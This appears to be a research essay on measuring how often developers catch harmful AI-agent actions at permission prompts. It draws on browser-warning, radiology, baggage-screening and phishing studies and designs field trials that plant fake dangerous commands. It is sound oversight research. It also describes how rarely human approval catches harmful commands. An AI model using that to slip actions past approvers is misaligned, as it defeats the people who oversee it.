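Firefox users were much more cautious in ordinary use than in the laboratory. Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the difference to the laboratory setting. In the study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 46% of participants said in a survey afterwards that they had continued past the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. If all of them would have turned back at home, the share of Firefox users who continued would fall from 80% to about 34%, almost exactly the rate in ordinary use. This match may be a coincidence, since the 46% covers users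 of two browsers and people are poor judges of what they would have done elsewhere.

The wording of the warning had also changed between the laboratory studies and 2013. The Firefox figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing a pre-release version. Those people were probably not unusually cautious, since they ignored malware warnings slightly more often than users of the standard version did (8.7% compared with 7.2%). About 1% of Firefox users had agreed to share such data, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that people who agree to this are more likely to click through warnings.

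Chrome's 70.2% lies within the range of the laboratory results for Firefox, so field users are not always more cautious than laboratory participants. Part of the gap between the browsers arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site and continues to another nine times. This user continues past one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome.

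Claude Code's approval rate depends on the same kind of design choice. A developer who approves one test command 97 times and denies three other requests has an approval rate of 97%. If the developer had clicked "don't ask again" the first time, the record would contain one approval and three denials, a rate of 25%. So an approval rate can rise or fall when a company changes which answers its agent saves, even if users make the same decisions.

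Many identity warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured websites, and the telemetry could not identify these. A user who turned back may therefore not have caught an attack, and the same is true of a user who denies a prompt. Malware and phishing warnings, however, appear only for sites on a list of known dangers that contains very few mistakes, so the share of users who turned back at these warnings is close to a true catch rate. That share was 93% for malware and 91% for phishing in Firefox, and 77% and 82% in Chrome.

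No comparable list exists for an agent's actions, because the same command can be routine in one project and disastrous in another. Even with a reliable list, the rate would depend on the mix of dangers. The share of Chrome users who ignored the same malware warning varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%. Akhawe and Felt think this happened because well-known sites sometimes loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, and users who trusted the site didn't believe the warning.

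Firefox users' odds of turning back were between 2.5 and 8 times as high in ordinary use as in the two laboratory studies at the bank's site. If the same gap applied to permission prompts, real developers would catch more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. Multiplying the testers' odds by those factors gives a catch rate between 28% and 56%, still well below the classifier's 89%.

The gap may well differ in size, or even in direction, for permission prompts. A browser warning fills the page with strong advice to leave, and a user who leaves often loses only the time it takes to find another website. A permission prompt is worded neutrally, and denying it stops work that the user has requested. Browser warnings are also rare for most people, while a developer may see dozens of prompts a day. Chrome users ignored the most common type of identity warning 81.8% of the time, but they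 ignored warnings about expired certificates, which they saw less often, 57.4% of the time. They also ignored the most common type fastest. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue, although sites with different faults may also differ in trustworthiness.

Telemetry can record how long people take to respond to permission prompts, which would help show whether they read what they approve. Among Chrome users who continued past an identity warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds. Among those who turned back, 47% decided within 3.5 seconds. Anthropic could publish decision times for permission prompts without revealing anything about users' projects. If most approvals of long, unfamiliar commands took under a second, few people could have read the commands.

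### Radiologists who read the same mammograms twice

The browser studies compared different people in the laboratory and at home. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared how nine experienced radiologists each read a set of screening mammograms in the clinic with how they later rated the same images in a laboratory. The laboratory set contained a higher share of notable cases than normal screening, and the researchers mixed in a further set that all nine rated.

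The radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another (p < 0.01). Gur and colleagues conclude that laboratory readings may be a poor guide to how well radiologists perform in practice and how much they differ. In the experiment with inserted mammograms, by contrast, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

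Real responsibility may have helped the radiologists in the clinic, where a patient depended on each decision. They presumably also had information that a laboratory session leaves out, such as a patient's history and earlier images. Similarly, a developer knows more about their own repository than a tester knows about a stranger's, which is a reason to expect better decisions in ordinary use when the harm depends on context. But reading mammograms is a radiologist's main task in both settings, while a developer at a permission prompt is usually trying to do something else. Developers in ordinary work therefore don't give the prompt the undivided attention that approvers give it in a supervision study.

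The choice of cases can make readers look more accurate in the clinic than in the laboratory even when their ability is the same. Suppose a radiologist has an 80% chance of recognising each of 100 cancers. In the clinic, the radiologist finds 80 and misses 20, ten of which are discovered later. Researchers who collect the 90 known cancers would calculate that the radiologist found 89% of them in the clinic. If the radiologist reads those 90 again in the laboratory, with the same 80% chance of recognising each, the expected result is 80%. Comparing telemetry with a laboratory test of approvers would create the same problem, because harmful actions that users denied are easier to find than those they approved without noticing.

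Radiologists differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory, which matters if a company wants to use a laboratory test to decide who may approve changes to a live system. Employees might score very differently because some take the test more seriously or guess its purpose sooner, even though they perform similarly at work. Choosing the people who test well would then add little safety.

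## Real tasks and long deployments with planted actions

Planting test requests in real work can let researchers observe real approvers, as telemetry does, while knowing which actions are harmful, as in a laboratory study. There are three main ways to do it. Participants can bring their own projects to a study, they can put their own money or property at risk, or an employer can let researchers hide an occasional test prompt in months of ordinary work.

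### Developers in their own repositories

One well-documented experiment on developers' own projects measured speed, not approvals. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks they already wanted done, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took two hours on average and developers earned $150 an hour, so their time alone cost about $74,000.

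An approval study of this kind would avoid the problem of putting an engineer in a stranger's repository. The developer would know whether yesterday's work had been committed and would expect to lose it if it hadn't. If researchers changed only the displayed text of the approval prompt, the files would be safe, but the developer would not know that when deciding.

Other threats would remain. METR's developers knew they were in a study, usually recorded their screens and received occasional feedback on the recordings. People who expect to be watched may read prompts more carefully. Developers paid by the hour also lose less from an interruption than developers with a deadline would. Each developer worked for only about 31 hours, which is too short for harmful prompts to be both realistically rare and numerous enough to analyze.

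With one planted action in every task, each developer would have faced about 15. If two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 246 decisions would be equivalent to about 63 independent ones, and a catch rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The developers would also soon expect a planted action in every task. Planting one action per developer would avoid that, but leave 16 decisions and a margin of about 15 points.

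Recruitment is difficult too. Of 51 developers who filled in METR's interest survey, about 20 met the requirements and could take part, and several of those dropped out. METR (2026) later reported that a larger trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, no longer gave a reliable signal. More developers were refusing to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably worsened the selection bias.

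An approval study would let developers keep using AI, but some would have to give up automatic approval and might refuse to take part. If those who refuse never see permission prompts at work, losing them would do little harm to an estimate for developers who do. Tasks that developers withhold are a bigger problem. If a study records the screen, a developer might leave out work on a live customer database, where missing a harmful command would do the most damage. Developers who read prompts more closely during such work would then look less careful in the study than they are.

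METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. Assigning tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but could mean that they work on unfamiliar code again.

### Money at risk, up to a limit

Participants could also let an agent spend their own money. Ethics committees are unlikely to let them lose $5,000, so researchers would have to cap the loss, which weakens the incentive to read prompts. In the earlier example, reading a prompt costs a developer 83 cents of time and raises the chance of catching a harmful action by 50 percentage points. If the developer can lose at most $50, reading is worthwhile only if at least one prompt in 30 is harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the cap would have to be at least about $1,670. A study with a low cap therefore has to make harmful prompts unrealistically frequent to give participants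 a reason to read.

Participants who know the researchers will refund any loss have little at stake, but keeping the refund secret means deceiving them about their own money. The volunteers may also be unusual, since many people would refuse to give an experimental agent access to their savings.

A field trial of a login method shows how protecting participants can undermine a test's realism. For *Alternative Authentication in the Wild*, Maguire and Renaud (2016) built a phone app that gave psychology students at the University of Glasgow access to lecture recordings. Students logged in by lining up four secret images. The researchers wanted the login to protect something students cared about, but they also had to avoid putting anyone at risk. The app therefore guarded nothing of real value, since students could get the same recordings from the school's website.

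The login failed in 161 of 387 attempts, and 23% of users gave up on the app after logging in. Much of the trouble arose because students double-tapped images to choose them when they registered, but had to swipe to line them up when they logged in. Many seem to have double-tapped at login too, which submitted the attempt too early. Maguire and Renaud concluded that a simple usability test would have exposed this and that they "ought not to have carried out this field test". They recommend several laboratory evaluations before any field trial.

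The earlier laboratory test of the method missed these problems, probably because logging in was the participants' main task and the images were on a large screen. So an inexpensive study can also give misleading results if it leaves out the work that a login or a permission prompt interrupts.

For most permission prompts, researchers can change the displayed text to make a loss look possible without putting any property at risk. To test an agent that pays bills, the software could hold a genuine payment, show the user a different recipient, and record whether the user approves. The user's own account would appear to be at risk, but researchers wouldn't need a cap or a refund.

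### How a planted prompt would work in ordinary use

In a long deployment, people keep their usual projects, deadlines and tools for months, and a test prompt appears only occasionally. Nobody seems to have published such a study of permission prompts, but most of the steps in one have precedents.

Staff first sign a general consent form, agreeing that their agent may show them test requests at some point in the next six months, without learning when or what kind. They must be able to refuse without their manager finding out. People who have just signed the form may be suspicious of every prompt, so the first test should come some weeks later. If researchers vary that delay at random and the catch rate falls as the delay gets longer, they can estimate how much the consent form was raising the catch rate.

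Software then chooses when to run a test, and it should give every prompt the same small chance of being one. If it ran exactly one test each calendar month, people could relax after each test until the next month began. For someone who answers 60 prompts a day over 21 working days a month, a chance of 1 in 1,260 gives one test a month on average. About 37% of months would contain no test, and some would contain two or more.

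Suppose a request to run a project's test suite is drawn for a test. The software holds the request and instead displays a command to delete the team's remote branches. Anthropic made the same kind of substitution in its study of paid testers, but they had no real project to worry about after clicking "yes". A developer who approves the deletion and then realises what the command does might shut down a server or wake a colleague. The software should therefore explain the test as soon as the developer answers, then continue with the original request. Because the explanation also warns people about future tests, the main catch rate should be calculated from each person's first test.

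Accidents can still happen when the planted command is kept away from the agent. A developer who prefers to run deletions themselves might deny the request and type the command in another window. The command therefore has to be harmless even if a person runs it, for instance because it names a server that doesn't exist. But the project's owner may know this and recognise the test. A team member could help choose a believable target, but could then no longer take part.

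For each test, the software logs the decision, how long it took, the product version and the permission mode. It must also log whether a person, a saved rule or a classifier made the decision. The share of ordinary prompts that are denied gives an approximate false-block rate. Researchers could also plant a few unusual but legitimate requests. If people denied those as often as the dangerous ones, they would be reacting to a request's oddness rather than its danger.

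A few people on the security team need a list of the tests. An employee who notices an agent trying to upload an access token should report it, and a security team that doesn't know it's a test might cancel every token in the company.

At the end, researchers tell everyone what they planted, ask what people suspected and allow them to withdraw their records. The results must also stay out of staff appraisals. A promise alone may not convince an employee who has approved the deletion of a database, and people who fear for their jobs would be more careful during the study than usual. The safest arrangement is for outside researchers to hold the only key that links records to names, and for the employer to see only results for large groups.

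### How many tests, and how often

Suppose researchers expect a catch rate of about 10% and want a 95% margin of error of three percentage points. The number of independent decisions they need is:

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 385

If each person gets three tests, and two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number of tests has to rise by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.4. That makes 539 tests, which requires 180 people. At an average of one test per person a month, the study takes three months. If a quarter of the participants dropped out before their first test, the researchers would have to recruit 240 people.

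The correlation matters a good deal, but nobody seems to have measured it for permission prompts. If 15% of approvers read every prompt and catch 68% of harmful actions, while the rest read nothing and catch none, the overall catch rate is again about 10%, but the correlation is 0.64. The same precision then requires 294 people with three tests each.

The tests also make harmful-looking prompts more common. The next table uses the earlier assumptions that a developer answers 60 prompts a day and that one real prompt in 3,000 is harmful.

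| Each person gets a test every | Time for three tests | Share of prompts that look harmful | Compared with no tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day | 3 days | 1 in 59 | 51 times as high |
| Week | 3 weeks | 1 in 273 | 11 times as high |
| Month | 3 months | 1 in 887 | 3.4 times as high |
| Year | 3 years | 1 in 2,500 | 1.2 times as high |

Daily tests would finish within a week but make dangerous prompts a routine part of the job. Yearly tests would hardly change what people expect, but the product would probably change a lot before they finished. Monthly tests seem a reasonable compromise, but they would still more than triple the prevalence of dangerous prompts. In the laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, misses fell by 14 percentage points when targets went from 1% of trials to 10%. If the same relationship held here, a 3.4-fold increase in prevalence would raise the catch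 rate by about seven points, more than twice the margin of error the researchers wanted. The effect may be much smaller at such low prevalence, as Evans and colleagues suspected for cancers in the clinic.

More participants would largely remove this conflict. If 385 people each get a single test, no earlier test can affect their decision, so their experience of harmful prompts is still natural. Their only warning is in the consent form. Such a study could finish in a month or two, but it needs more than twice as many people as the three-month version. Using only each person's first test from the 180-person study would give a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is good enough for many purposes.

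### Test images in airport baggage

Airports already plant tests in real work. Threat image projection systems add a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer detects it, the system reveals that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these images (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Previous studies had reported rates of about 80% and 90%.

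These rates are far above the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, but searching for threats is a baggage screener's main job. Screeners also know that the tests occur, and at many airports EU rules require anyone who scores below a minimum to retrain and pass an examination before returning to work. That rule may be sensible for airport security, but it means the tests measure what people do when their job depends on the results.

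Some of the images are also too easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% either had a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images where the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it was in baggage.

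Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall, so the unrealistic images could have inflated the result by at most six points. The inflation could be much larger when people catch few of the planted items. If 34% of planted prompts looked fake and approvers denied only those, their catch rate would be 34% even though they hadn't stopped any convincing ones. Researchers should mix planted prompts with real ones and have developers outside the study try to pick out the fakes.

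Airports use test images partly to make threats more common, which helps screeners but is a problem for measurement. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. When they added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the session or in one block, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A further experiment suggested that students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

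The benefit went mainly to targets that resembled the planted ones. An approver who has seen several planted deletions may therefore get better at noticing deletions but not stolen passwords. A later catch rate for deletions would then be too high, and it would be of little use for estimating how often approvers catch other kinds of harm. Varying the planted actions helps, although people may still learn to look for anything strange.

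### Phishing tests at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or install harmful software. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of one company over 15 months. Each received eight fake emails, in random order and at random times. Staff clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32% of employees clicked at least once.

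*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed data from 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, who received about one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Of these staff, 56% clicked at least once. Planted tests can evidently run for months in real workplaces without stopping the work.

A click rate doesn't translate directly into a catch rate. Lain and colleagues had no record of who opened an email, so an employee who never saw a message counted the same as one who recognised it as fraud. Permission prompts are better in this respect because the agent waits for an answer.

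The phishing results help with the sample-size calculation. If every click had been independent and every person equally likely to click, about 37% of the employees in the 15-month study would have clicked on at least one of eight emails. The actual figure was lower because some people clicked repeatedly. Under a standard model in which each person has their own click rate, the results imply a correlation of about 0.06 between one person's responses. With that value, 144 people with three tests each would be enough. But 0.2 is a safer assumption, because approving without reading may be a more stable habit than clicking on a bad email.

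Click rates at UC San Diego Health depended heavily on the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. The average over the ten emails was 12.6%. If those ten represent all the phishing emails staff might receive, that average has a margin of error of about seven points, despite the thousands of people behind each figure. Reducing it to three points would take more than 40 different emails. Similarly, a planted-prompt study can't precisely estimate the rate for "dangerous commands" in general, even with 385 participants, if they all see the same five commands.

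Ho and colleagues argue that this variation makes a control group essential. A company that sends a tempting email in January and an obvious one in June will see fewer clicks even if nobody has learned anything. Ho and colleagues also calculated that a study needs 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Estimating one catch rate in a workplace is therefore much easier than comparing two training programmes.

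Technical faults can look like human decisions. In each of two months at UC San Diego Health, an email filter intercepted nearly all the messages for one group of staff, and the researchers discarded that group's results for the month. In some early campaigns, Microsoft's software could open links automatically, so the researchers removed every click from a Microsoft address. In an approval study, a saved rule that automatically approves a planted command would also look like a human decision.

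Employees may also learn to recognise the tests. In the 15-month study, the company put warnings on many of the fake emails but not on real suspicious ones, and Lain and colleagues acknowledge that some staff may have learned to associate the warnings with exercises. Users could similarly recognise a swapped permission prompt by a half-second delay or a slightly different font.

Colleagues can warn each other too. The medical centre sent each month's emails on roughly one day, so anyone who spotted one could quickly alert others. Randomly timing each person's email makes such warnings harder. Warnings are especially likely to distort results from planted prompts when the catch rate is low. If the true rate is 10% and another 5% of participants deny the command only because a colleague has described it, the measured rate rises to 15%, which is outside the three-point margin. Researchers can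 vary the commands and ask about warnings afterwards, but they can't expect participants to keep quiet about an agent that seemed about to delete their work.

Even without gossip, the tests may change how people behave. Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found that phishing training works mainly by reminding people of the threat, because employees rarely read the material. In the earlier 15-month study, however, the group that saw a training page after falling for an email later clicked more often than the group that didn't see one. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe.

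An explanation after a planted prompt might remind a developer to read commands, or it might lead the developer to assume that somebody will always step in before anything dangerous runs. That false sense of safety would distort later results, and it could outlast the study and leave the developer less careful with real commands.

### Consent and trust

Employees at both workplaces knew they might receive fake phishing emails, but nobody asked for their individual consent to the research or held a general debriefing. The researchers received only anonymous data. In the 15-month study, the company promised the researchers that it would not use the results to assess employees. UC San Diego Health told its staff directly that the results would not affect their employment.

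Both research teams argue that they added little risk, because the tests were already part of company practice and staff face real phishing anyway. Lain and colleagues accept that such tests can waste time and create distrust, but judge that their scientific value justifies running them. The company cancelled one test, a fake email imitating a chief executive's request for money, because it caused so much confusion.

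The argument is weaker for permission prompts. Few companies are likely to routinely show staff fake deletion commands already, so researchers would be adding a burden instead of studying an existing one. This gives them good reason to ask for consent first, even though some people will refuse and the rest will be slightly more alert.

A dispute in 2021 shows what can happen when researchers test people without their consent. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would accept it. When the maintainers found out, they objected to losing time to an experiment on themselves, even though the researchers meant no harm. A senior maintainer stopped accepting contributions from the whole university, including from people who had nothing to do with the research. The researchers apologised and withdrew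 their paper.

Planted actions can make staff stop trusting the agent, the security team or the next research project. Someone who has seen several fake commands may also mistake a real one for another exercise. This is unsafe only if they approve the command because they think it's a test.

### Money, time and a changing product

METR paid developers for all their working time in its first trial. At the same rate, a study of 385 developers, each working for two hours on their own projects with one planted action, would cost about $115,000. At $50 an hour it would cost about $38,000, but METR found that people were harder to recruit and keep at that rate. If the same share of interested developers completed the study as in the first trial, about 1,230 would have to express interest.

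In a long deployment, the employer already pays for the work. Paying 385 people $150 each for an hour to cover the consent form and a final interview would cost about $58,000. It is harder to find a company that will let outsiders alter what its developers see, and then to build software that does this without breaking anything. Researchers also give up control over the tasks, the agent's behaviour and the number of prompts each person sees.

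A product can change before the study ends. A three-month study that began on 1 July 2026 would have been about halfway through when Claude Code's default permission mode changed. Anthropic says administrators can fix one mode for their whole organisation, so researchers could keep conditions constant. But they would then be measuring a mode that most new sessions on some plans no longer use.

METR's two trials also suggest that results can go out of date quickly. In the first, with AI tools from early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the second, returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower, and METR considers the data very weak. A catch rate could change as fast if a newer agent asks for different things. Findings about people, such as how quickly they get used to a prompt, probably stay valid longer than the catch rate for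 one version of one agent.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Threats it reduces | Threats it keeps or adds | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study with one feature changed | The threat that the change targets, such as low motivation or a missing second task | Most of the others | Participants' time and a test environment |
| Participants' own projects | Unfamiliar code and low stakes | Awareness of the study, short sessions and frequent tests; participants hold back sensitive tasks | High hourly pay, difficult recruitment, planted actions that fit each project |
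| Participants' own money, with a cap | Low stakes when the harm is financial | Awareness of the study and short sessions; a low cap requires frequent harmful prompts; unusual volunteers | Strict ethics review, repayment of losses |
| Months of ordinary work with rare tests | Low stakes, short sessions, frequent harmful prompts, unrepresentative approvers and most awareness of the study | Some people refuse; colleagues warn each other; repeated tests make people alert | Hundreds of participants, months of work, less control, possible damage to trust, product changes |

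A laboratory study is enough to test which of two prompts works better, because much of the distortion affects both groups equally. It is also enough to test whether people can recognise a danger at all. If well-paid participants with plenty of time can't tell that a script sends data to an outside server, busy developers in a long deployment are unlikely to notice it either.

A deployment also isn't worth running if no plausible result would change the decision. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. A company choosing between that classifier and manual approval for the same commands doesn't need to know whether real users catch 15% or 40% of them, since both rates are far below 89%.

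A deployment is easier to justify when a team's manual approval is the last check before changes to a live system, and the team needs to know how much harm gets past it. But such teams are often small. Twenty people with three tests each would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points around a catch rate of 10%, so several organisations would have to use the same planted actions and pool their records to get a more precise estimate.
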